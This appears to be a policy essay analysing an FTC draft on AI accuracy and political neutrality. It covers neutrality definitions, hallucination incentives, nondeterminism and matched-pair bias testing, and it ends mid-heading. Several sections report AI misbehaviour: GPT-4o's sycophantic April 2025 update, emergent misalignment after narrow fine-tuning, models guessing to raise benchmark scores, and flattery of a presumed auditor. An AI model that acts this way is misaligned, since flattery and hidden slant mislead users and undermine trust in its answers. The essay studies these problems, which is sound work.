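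*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, defines the neutral answer as the one with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Researchers survey people on each side of an issue and ask whether an answer represents their view fairly. Suppose 85 percent of one side and 50 percent of the other approve of one answer, while 65 percent of both approve of an alternative. CHAI would choose the alternative, although fewer people approve of it overall if the sides are equally large. This gives regulators a number to work with but doesn't establish the truth, since both sides might approve of an answer that leaves out a fact neither likes.

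In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that developers can only approximate neutrality, because people disagree about what is neutral and because training data, algorithms and users all introduce bias. A related Stanford HAI brief, *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, adds that the middle of the political spectrum is itself a political position. A chatbot that always takes the middle position therefore sides against everyone who thinks the truth lies at one end.

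### One answer, six standards

Suppose a state has raised its minimum wage. A user pastes in a report by an association of restaurant owners and writes, "Using this report, tell me in no more than two sentences whether the increase caused job losses." The report estimates a loss of 4,000 jobs. Suppose also that equally careful studies, which the association does not mention, found no measurable loss.

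The chatbot replies, "Yes. The report estimates that the increase eliminated about 4,000 jobs." Another version gives the same reply and adds, "Other studies found no measurable loss."

| Standard | Short reply | Reply with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Gives the estimate correctly, but "yes" is unproven | The same, plus another true statement |
| Calibration | Too confident, given mixed evidence | Better, though it still opens with "yes" |
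| Match to training text | Good if most writers on the subject say yes | Good if writers usually mention both findings |
| Faithfulness to the source | Passes | Fails, because the report has no such statement |
| Doing what the user asked | Passes | Fails, because it has three sentences |
| Even-handedness | Gives one side | Gives both sides |

The added sentence makes the reply better by some standards and worse by others. If a company had trained its chatbot to add such sentences, the FTC would have to decide which standard the user cared about before it could decide whether the company had designed the system to produce "a worse output." The user asked for a short answer based on one report, which suggests a preference for the short reply. But someone about to vote on the next increase might want the extra sentence.

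Two of the table's verdicts are also provisional. One answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, because calibration depends on how often the model is right across many answers given with similar confidence. The short reply may also be part of an even-handed pattern. If another user pastes in a trade union's report that found no losses, and the chatbot answers "No" just as bluntly, it has treated the two sides alike, even though each reply is one-sided.

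Now suppose the chatbot adds its caveat to the employers' report but leaves it off the union's. Every factual statement about the studies is still true, so a benchmark of factual questions would not reveal the slant. A tester would notice it only by comparing the two replies. This kind of slant seems closer to the FTC's concern than a chatbot getting the capital of Australia wrong.

### No neutral baseline, no single best answer

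Critics of the draft claim that no unaltered model exists and that most questions have no best answer. These two claims are easy to confuse.

ZwillGen's objection that design choices shape a model at every level is a strong one. A freshly pretrained model will name Sydney as Australia's capital as often as its training text does, so if the FTC asked developers to stop altering their models, it would be asking for less accurate ones.

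Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF have shown that the FTC can't use an untouched model as its baseline, but for many questions it can use the facts. They object that the FTC treats an AI system like a measuring instrument whose readings are right or wrong. A thermometer is also the product of design choices, and its readings can still be wrong because the temperature doesn't depend on the design. In the same way, a chatbot can be wrong about a date or the text of a law, however it was designed.

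The groups go further and call accuracy "incoherent" for large language models. They accept that individual statements can be right or wrong, and that accuracy makes sense for a medical classifier tested on labelled cases. But they argue that it no more applies to a model's behaviour as a whole than to a search engine's algorithm. This is overstated. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its published questions and on questions it keeps private, the scores correlated at 0.991. Factual reliability, at least on questions of this type, looks like a stable property of a whole model. The groups are right that no such score covers everything people do with a chatbot.

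ZwillGen uses a small experiment to illustrate the claim that there is no best answer. The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All of them named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. Claude and Gemini also chose Henry Ford, while ChatGPT chose Albert Einstein. The chatbots differed more in the other people they went on to suggest. For example, ChatGPT and Claude included Ronald Reagan, and Gemini included Dwight Eisenhower. ZwillGen considers all the lists defensible and notes that even Einstein's eligibility depends on whether a naturalized American counts.

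ZwillGen asked one question and reports one answer from each chatbot. Some of the differences may be random variation, and ChatGPT might have named Ford on another try. Disagreement also doesn't prove that a question has no best answer, since three students can disagree about a sum. The experiment therefore illustrates ZwillGen's conclusion without adding much evidence for it. The conclusion rests on the question ZwillGen chose, because people have no agreed way to measure influence.

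We can tell that some lists are worse than others even if no list is best. A list of three forgotten film actors would be worse than any of the three lists ZwillGen received, however those are ranked. The FTC's phrase about intentionally producing "a worse output" requires only such a comparison. That helps the agency with gross distortions but not much with modest ones, because a developer who ordered its chatbot always to include Reagan, or always to leave him out, would still get lists within the reasonable range. For modest distortions, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a point when it warns that the FTC would be making subjective decisions about "the best possible output". Cato sees a precedent in February 2026, when the agency warned Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users.

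### Separating opinions from standards of evidence

David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on forecasting, have proposed a way to judge a model on contested subjects without first deciding who is right. They present it in a journal article, *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (2026), and in a Manifund funding proposal, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*. They point out that President Trump's July 2025 order on federal AI purchases requires both neutrality and truth-seeking but gives no guidance for when these conflict. For example, a model that was neutral about whether the Earth is flat would not be truthful.

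Their framework has two scales. Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to favour certain views, people or institutions. Epistemic integrity (EI) is the quality of its reasoning, including whether it tests hypotheses impartially, weighs evidence objectively, recalls facts correctly and makes well-calibrated forecasts. From these they derive a measure of ideological bias:

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

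Suppose a model has a viewpoint preference of 0.6. Its bias is 0.06 if its epistemic integrity is 0.9, and 0.30 if its integrity is 0.5. With perfect integrity, the bias is zero however strong the preference, because Rozado and Tetlock do not count a preference as bias if it results from following the evidence.

They propose four kinds of test. The first measures whether a model describes one side's politicians, institutions and ideas more favourably. They consider this the least conclusive test, because the sides may really differ. The second checks whether the model holds opposing claims to the same standard of evidence. The third checks whether it can state each side's arguments without caricature, and the fourth checks whether its facts and forecasts are equally good regardless of which side they favour.

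The test of consistent standards is the most useful to a regulator. In the minimum-wage case, a tester could describe a study to the model and ask how good its methods are, then describe the same study with the opposite result. If the model praises the methods when the study finds job losses but criticizes them when it finds none, the tester can conclude that the model is inconsistent without knowing how the minimum wage affects employment. Rozado has reported such tests on thirty models, with material ranging from mathematical proofs to policy data.

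A careful reader may reasonably examine a study more closely when its result contradicts a large body of earlier work, so unequal scrutiny is a clear fault only if the existing evidence is fairly balanced. Somebody has to judge whether it is. Testers can avoid most of this difficulty by asking only about methods, or by changing an irrelevant detail, such as the political party of a study's author.

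The bias formula is less suitable as a legal standard. Epistemic integrity combines several abilities, and turning them into one number requires choosing how much each should count. An average can also hide the conduct the FTC has in mind. A model that reasons well about almost everything but distorts the evidence on one subject its owner cares about will have high overall integrity and low calculated bias, so a regulator would need to calculate the figures separately for each subject. The formula also gives zero bias to any model without a viewpoint preference, even one that reasons equally badly about both sides.

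Rozado and Tetlock still offer part of a usable standard. The FTC could test whether a model applies the same rules to both sides, even when the agency could not determine which side is right. Whether a company promised consumers such consistency is a separate question that depends on what it told them.

### How much is verifiable?

Sayyed proposes confining the FTC to verifiable claims. He accepts that accuracy is a meaningful benchmark for factual questions, but the FTC's own account of how people use AI also includes relationships, personal development and spirituality, where several answers may be defensible. He argues that the agency cannot establish as fact what the best marriage advice or the best persuasive essay would be, and notes that under its Deception Statement it generally leaves subjective claims and correctly stated opinions alone.

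A company's claim about its aims, such as "truth-seeking", can be false even when nobody can grade its chatbot's answers. For example, a company might promise marriage advice that serves only the user's interests while training its chatbot to recommend a business partner's paid counselling service. The FTC could prove that promise false without deciding what the best advice was.

The claims Sayyed lists as verifiable are about instructions and sources, so they do not cover the chatbot that adds a caveat only to employers' reports. But a tester can verify that difference in treatment too. The agency could therefore limit itself to verifiable matters and still address politics, provided that it tests for consistency and does not judge the disputed conclusions.

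## How do wrong or slanted answers arise when nobody intends them?

Suppose a tester confirms that a chatbot adds a caveat to employers' reports but not to unions'. The tester has found a slant but doesn't yet know its cause. Someone at the company may have ordered it, but language models also make mistakes and develop slants for reasons nobody at the company chose.

### Four kinds of cause

One can sort these cases by whether the answers lean consistently in one direction, and by what the developer knew and wanted.

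| Cause | Consistent lean? | Did the developer know? | Did the developer seek it? | Treatment in the FTC's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | No | Not relevant | No | Excused as a limitation |
| Unintended skew | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Known side effect | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Deliberate steering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deceptive if users neither expect it nor know of it |

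The FTC has only two categories, which it sets out in footnote 46. It attributes hallucinations to "technological and resource limitations that AI systems necessarily reflect", rather than to anyone's choice to pursue aims that users would not reasonably expect (quoted in Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026, a comment joined by 19 other states and the District of Columbia).

Developers can often reduce an unintended skew once they learn of it, so it is hard to say that AI systems "necessarily" have it. A known side effect does result from a decision, but the developer may have made that decision for a goal that users share, such as a friendlier tone.

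Hallucination does not fit any single row of the table, because the word describes false statements whatever their pattern. A model asked for someone's birthday may hallucinate at random, giving a different wrong date each time, or consistently, always giving the same wrong date.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The software that runs a language model draws each token at random, and engineers adjust the odds with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The imaginary model that gave "Canberra" 90 percent and "Sydney" 8 percent would then write "Sydney" less than once in a hundred tries, instead of about once in twelve. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at zero, the software should always take the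 most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

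Rounding can cause the same question to get different answers. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates this effect from the randomness of sampling, since fixing one does not fix the other.

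According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such numerical differences have little effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, but a considerable effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Contested questions may well fall in that range. If someone asks whether a minimum wage increase reduced employment, and the model is almost evenly split between opening with "Yes" and "No", a tiny numerical difference could determine which answer the user reads.

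Operators can remove this kind of variation. When He and colleagues used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a version with an average slowdown of about 34 percent. A company that prefers speed has in a sense chosen to let its answers vary, but random differences don't favour any objective, so the FTC has little reason to care. Removing them wouldn't make a model more accurate either, because it would repeat the same answer whether right or wrong.

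Answers also vary with the wording of the question. ZwillGen cites research in which models that could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, often failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. Repeating the same question would not have helped much, because the failure came from its wording. Such failures look random only across many users who phrase their questions differently. Two people who ask about the minimum wage in different but equally neutral words may get different answers, and a tester could mistake the difference for a political one.

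### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed explanation of hallucination. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper divides the problem into two parts, one for each stage of training.

For pretraining, they imagine a body of text without a single false statement and prove that a model trained on it should still be expected to make errors. The proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen errors. Any language model can sort them, because one can count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must also write many falsehoods:

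error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures one form of miscalibration. Both are usually small. For a birthday, V/E is 1/364, because one date is correct and 364 are wrong, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If nothing in the training text helps a model distinguish true birthdays from false ones, it will misclassify about half of them, and the formula then implies that almost every birthday it writes will be wrong.

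How often a model gets facts wrong depends on how often those facts recur in its training text. If 20 percent of the birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Statisticians use similar reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species turned up only once, many more probably did not turn up at all. Country capitals appear often, so models rarely get them wrong, and a real model would be unlikely to name Sydney as Australia's capital 8 percent of the time.

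Despite the proof, a finished product need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that uses a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but they argue that it has not done so enough because of how developers grade their models.

Most benchmarks work like an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should guess. To change this, Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the probability that an answer is correct is p, the expected score for giving it is

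p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60 percent confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say that it doesn't know. If errors cost nothing, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. A revised version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of the result. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors. A developer choosing between them on accuracy alone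 would still pick o4-mini, because it got slightly more answers right.

The *Nature* version also describes an experiment with four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic that were at or near the frontier in late 2025. The researchers put 4,326 questions to each model and told it how they would score the answers. When the penalty for a wrong answer was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. As a simple remedy, the researchers had each model answer twice and decline if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. When the questions stated the penalty, the remedy raised the scores of all four models.

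### Is a guessing threshold a technological limitation?

The Massachusetts Attorney General warns that hallucinations may eventually become "abatable outputs stemming from developers' design choices". The research by Kalai and colleagues suggests this is already partly true. A model's lack of reliable information about an obscure birthday is a limitation, but whether it states a date anyway depends partly on how its developer trained and graded it.

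Some apparent limitations of AI technology come from the design of a particular model. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, correctly found one. Step-by-step reasoning costs more to run, so a company that kept selling the first model after releasing the second could still blame a "resource limitation", even though it had chosen how much to spend.

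A developer that keeps a model guessing because guesses raise its published scores is accepting less reliable answers for the sake of its own marketing. Users don't ask a chatbot to serve that goal, and few would expect it to. Read literally, the FTC's description of steering covers this practice, even though the agency says it will excuse the kind of hallucination that results. The FTC surely did not mean to prohibit ordinary efforts to raise benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues describe the effect as inadvertent. But if a developer knows of their research and keeps the same incentives, the extra errors are a known side effect.

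The developer can reasonably argue that no threshold suits everyone. As Kalai and colleagues observe, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of an elevator. A regulator could probably fault only an extreme threshold, or one that contradicted the company's advertising.

A confidence threshold could also slant answers if it varied with the subject. For example, a chatbot might answer at 50 percent confidence when the likely answer favours one political party, but only at 90 percent when it favours the other. Each refusal would look like sensible caution, yet users would see far more answers that favour the first party. The FTC would do better to ask whether a company applied its threshold evenly than whether the resulting errors were "technological".

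### Leans from text, raters and rewards

Training text is the most obvious source of unintended skew. It contains "errors, biases, and outdated information", according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science*, and a model learns these along with everything else. Training data can also skew AI systems that don't produce text. The Massachusetts Attorney General cites a genetic tool that was built with plenty of data, mostly from one racial group, and was less accurate for patients who were not white.

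People's judgements during post-training can introduce further skew, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue. Less obviously, training a model only on facts may do so too. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence of this. Earlier research had suggested that models leaned somewhat to the right after pretraining and moved left after post-training. Developers were pursuing helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness at once, so nobody could tell which aim was responsible for the shift.

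Fulay and colleagues studied reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during post-training so that people do not have to judge each one. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic, and had reward models score them. Three publicly available reward models trained on human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

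The researchers then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: facts about entities in Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit falsehoods from models, and simple facts and falsehoods generated by AI. They removed the little political content they found. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and in eleven of the twelve combinations, left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, and reversed on taxes.

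The researchers could not explain this. They wondered whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a stylistic habit, such as using "not" more often. A very simple model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar pattern on the AI-generated facts but not on the other three datasets. On a topic like climate change, the left-leaning statement in a pair may sometimes have been closer to the science the models had learned, in which case part of the lean would reflect evidence. That explanation seems less likely for labour unions.

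This is one experiment from 2024 on models that are small by today's standards, and it measured scores rather than a finished chatbot's answers. It cannot establish that current chatbots lean left, or why they would. But it does show how a developer could train only for truth, as the FTC seems to want, and still produce a political lean. To remove the lean, the developer would have to adjust the results of training on facts for the sake of neutrality. The FTC treats accuracy and neutrality as parts of the same promise, and would have to decide which of them the developer had served.

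### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. This can change the model's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

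*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes a test of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. After the model was fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the share of its answers that graders considered misaligned rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and its score on MASK, an honesty benchmark, fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran could raise its honesty score above the original level, but at least a fifth of its answers remained misaligned.

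Researchers chose the bad examples deliberately in these experiments. A company could do something similar by accident, for example by fine-tuning a chatbot on transcripts of its most aggressive salespeople. If that chatbot then began misleading people about medicine or politics, an outsider might suspect a plan, even though nobody at the company had thought about either subject. This is particularly relevant to businesses that adapt someone else's model, and Arnold & Porter expects the FTC's theory to cover those businesses.

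Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task did broad damage that was uneven across questions. They could partly predict how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards by examining its internal activity on test questions before fine-tuning. They also varied the training schedule but found no convincing way to teach the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. A developer might therefore foresee a skew but be unable to avoid it without giving up the fine-tuning or changing the examples. If developers begin to run such checks routinely, they will find it harder to call the resulting skews unforeseen.

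### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. The model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Engineers call such behaviour sycophancy. The model leaned consistently toward whatever the user already thought, rather than in a political direction.

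OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. In post-training, the company combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

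OpenAI had some warning. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and some expert testers reported that the new version "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had not asked the testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. Although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI did not test for it before release. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' unease and launched the update.

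OpenAI also writes that "we didn't catch this before launch". If so, the company knew of a risk but not that this version of the model had the problem, and the flattery was at first an unintended skew. One could argue instead that OpenAI had enough information to find the problem and chose not to look. The FTC's draft has no rule for choosing between these descriptions. The choice could matter if the agency sought refunds for a similar failure, because the Section 19 test includes what a reasonable person "would have known".

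Developers in the industry now commonly know that training on human feedback encourages models to agree with users. This general knowledge cannot be enough to make every slant a known side effect, because almost no slant would then count as unintended. It seems more sensible to ask whether the developer had evidence about the particular model it was selling, such as a failed test or a pattern of complaints.

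OpenAI had such evidence within days. It completed the release on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it knew the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Had it kept the update because people were using ChatGPT more, the model would have been the same, but the flattery would have become a known side effect because OpenAI knew about it and chose to keep selling the model. Had it then given the thumbs-up signal more weight to increase the flattery, that would have been deliberate steering.

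## Can a model's answers alone show that it was steered?

OpenAI explained why its GPT-4o update flattered people, but investigators can't count on a company to do that. Journalists, academics and rival firms usually have only the answers that any customer could get. If they carefully collect enough of these answers, they can show that a model leans one way and roughly how far, but it is much harder to establish why.

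### How an outside tester works

A tester would probably begin with matched pairs of prompts. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, paired subjects such as socialism with capitalism and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They also paired religions. When asked to criticize Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten harms. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticized particular laws and movements instead, though either answer would be defensible on its own.

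Choosing fair pairs is difficult. Phan and colleagues also matched Obama with Reagan, but the two presidents did different things in office, so honest accounts of them will differ. Testers can reduce this problem by using many pairs, so that the peculiarities of one matter less, and by asking for both praise and criticism of each subject. Phan and colleagues did both, with 50 pairs and five wordings of the request.

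Because models choose their words partly at random, a tester should also send each prompt several times, in a fresh conversation each time. Repeats show whether the difference between the answers to paired prompts is stable. They don't replace additional pairs, because one answer to each prompt in 400 pairs reveals more about a model's politics in general than ten answers to each prompt in 40 pairs.

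The graders should not know which company's model wrote an answer, since they may have opinions about the company. The tester should also send the same prompts to other companies' models and to older and newer versions of the model being tested, and record the dates and settings.

### A worked example

Imagine that a tester sends a model 400 matched pairs, each prompt once, and counts refusals.

| | Refuses second version | Answers second version |
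|---|---|---|
| Refuses first version | 8 | 40 |
| Answers first version | 12 | 340 |

The model refused the first version 48 times (12 percent) and the second 20 times (5 percent), a difference of 7 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 348 pairs where the model treated both versions alike. That leaves 52 pairs. If the political side made no difference, each of these would be like a coin toss, and about 26 would fall each way. The test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

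(40 − 12)² / (40 + 12) = 784 / 52 ≈ 15.1

Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, and a value of 15.1 or more only about one time in 10,000. The tester can therefore discount random variation as the explanation. The size of the lean is less certain. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3.5 to 10.5 points.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If most of the 40 one-sided refusals came from different wordings of one question about abortion, the tester would have learned little about other subjects. Very large tests can detect leans too small to matter. With 40,000 pairs, a split of 2,100 to 1,900 gives a statistic of 10, though the refusal rates differ by only half a point. A tester who examines 150 topics separately, using the one-in-twenty threshold, should expect seven or eight false alarms.

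Suppose that the first version always requests a speech against immigration and the second a speech in favour. At one company, the people who compared answers during post-training gave lower ratings to those with harsh language. Speeches against immigration contained more of it, so the model learned to refuse them. Nobody there ran a matched-pair test, so the lean is an unintended skew.

A second company trained its model not to harass ethnic groups. Its staff ran these 400 pairs before launch and got this same table, but launched anyway because loosening the refusals let through more abuse. The model's lean is a known side effect of that training. At a third company, an executive wanted fewer speeches against immigration in circulation and told the engineers to make the model refuse to write them, which is deliberate steering.

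McNemar's statistic is 15.1 for all three companies. One can put the difficulty in terms of odds:

odds of steering after the test = odds before × (probability of this table if steered / probability if not)

A tester might start out thinking that accident is four times as likely as steering. If the table is equally probable under both explanations, accident is still four times as likely after the tester sees it. Testing another 4,000 pairs would narrow the range around the 7 points but wouldn't change those odds.

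### What the developers measured

In two of the best-known tests, companies measured their own products. For its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI model, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. OpenAI's reference answers also scored above zero.

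OpenAI tested its own models for bias and published the results. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions consistently biased the answers more than charged conservative ones. If this asymmetry persists in later models, OpenAI can hardly claim that it didn't know about it.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The share among political responses would be higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones.

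In the second test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic sent six models 1,350 matched pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts requested essays, stories, jokes and analysis from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether each model had engaged equally well with both sides. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89, and Meta's Llama 4 66.

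Anthropic designed the test and used a Claude model to grade it, so it is mildly reassuring that Anthropic's models did not come first. However, the company told Claude in a system prompt to be even-handed and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt, so the scores reflect differences in configuration as well as differences between models. Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions, so others can repeat the test.

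### What outsiders measured

In the largest independent study, which used people as graders, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford collected 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymized answers head to head and made 180,126 evaluations. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that they saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. Democrats also saw this slant, but perceived it as milder. People perceived OpenAI's models as the most slanted, four times as slanted as Google's, and xAI's as the second most slanted.

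Perceived slant is useful for measuring how answers strike the public, which matters in consumer protection, but it is a poor measure of accuracy. Hall acknowledges that people may not see a factually correct answer as neutral.

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put the same questions to six newer models. It limited each answer to 30 words and sorted the answers by hand according to whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The *Post* repeated each question five times and found the results fairly stable. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

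OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room to add context. This is a reasonable complaint about a 30-word limit, since the second side of an argument is easy to cut, but Gemini usually fitted both sides within the limit. A more serious limitation is that the *Post* used the models through the developer interface with its own system prompt, so it did not test quite the same products that consumers use.

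Phan and colleagues graded whether a model was equally helpful to both sides separately from whether it described them with the same tone and framing. The table shows their framing scores beside the results from Anthropic's test and the *Post*'s. Higher numbers are better in the first two columns, and lower numbers are better in the last.

| Company | Even-handedness (Nov. 2025) | Consistent framing (May 2026) | Only left-leaning arguments (June 2026) |
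|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 38.0% (GPT-5.5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 40.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 25.2% (Grok 4.3) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |

The numbers differ mainly because the tests measure different things, though the models also changed between tests. When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's pairs on GPT-5.5, it scored 90 percent, compared with 38 percent for framing. It helped both sides about equally but described them differently. Both a company advertising the 90 percent and a regulator complaining about the 38 percent could be telling the truth.

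### Who seems to be asking

A model's answers can depend on whom it appears to be talking to. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. That figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the prompt began by saying that a conservative Republican was asking, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when it said that a progressive Democrat was.

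Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models to describe the likely asker when the prompt gave no identity. Nearly all the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. In a separate test, the models indicated 75 percent of the time that the unnamed asker wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the leftward lean is real under ordinary test conditions, but conclude that such tests partly measure flattery of the presumed tester. They grant that some of the shift probably occurs because models treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one.

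This matters to the FTC because a chatbot that shifts its answers toward each user's views is more like the flattering GPT-4o than like one built to spread its maker's ideology. A single test in which the asker isn't identified would make the two look alike.

### Questionnaires and free answers

Many older studies used multiple-choice quizzes such as the Political Compass, which few people would give to a chatbot. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-leaning statements in that quiz and 20 left-leaning ones, so a model that tends to agree with any statement will score too far to the right.

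Researchers disagree about how forced-choice questions affect models' answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which cultural effects grew stronger when models could answer freely, and another that found fairly consistent results in both formats. A multiple-choice score therefore does not reliably predict what users will read. Role-play can also change how firmly models take a position, which graders in Khetan and Khetan's *PoliticsBench* (2026) rated from 0 to 5. Answers to direct political questions averaged 3.08, while answers in unfolding role-play scenarios about matters such as a workplace union vote averaged 4.47.

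A sensible precaution is to test a model in several formats and trust only the leans that hold across them. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Side Are You On?*, using 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries. They had nine models respond to each post in five multiple-choice formats, in a reply and in a comment, and discarded cases where a model supported the post in one format and opposed it in another. This makes the results more trustworthy, but they describe only the subjects on which a model is consistent.

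### Graders with leanings of their own

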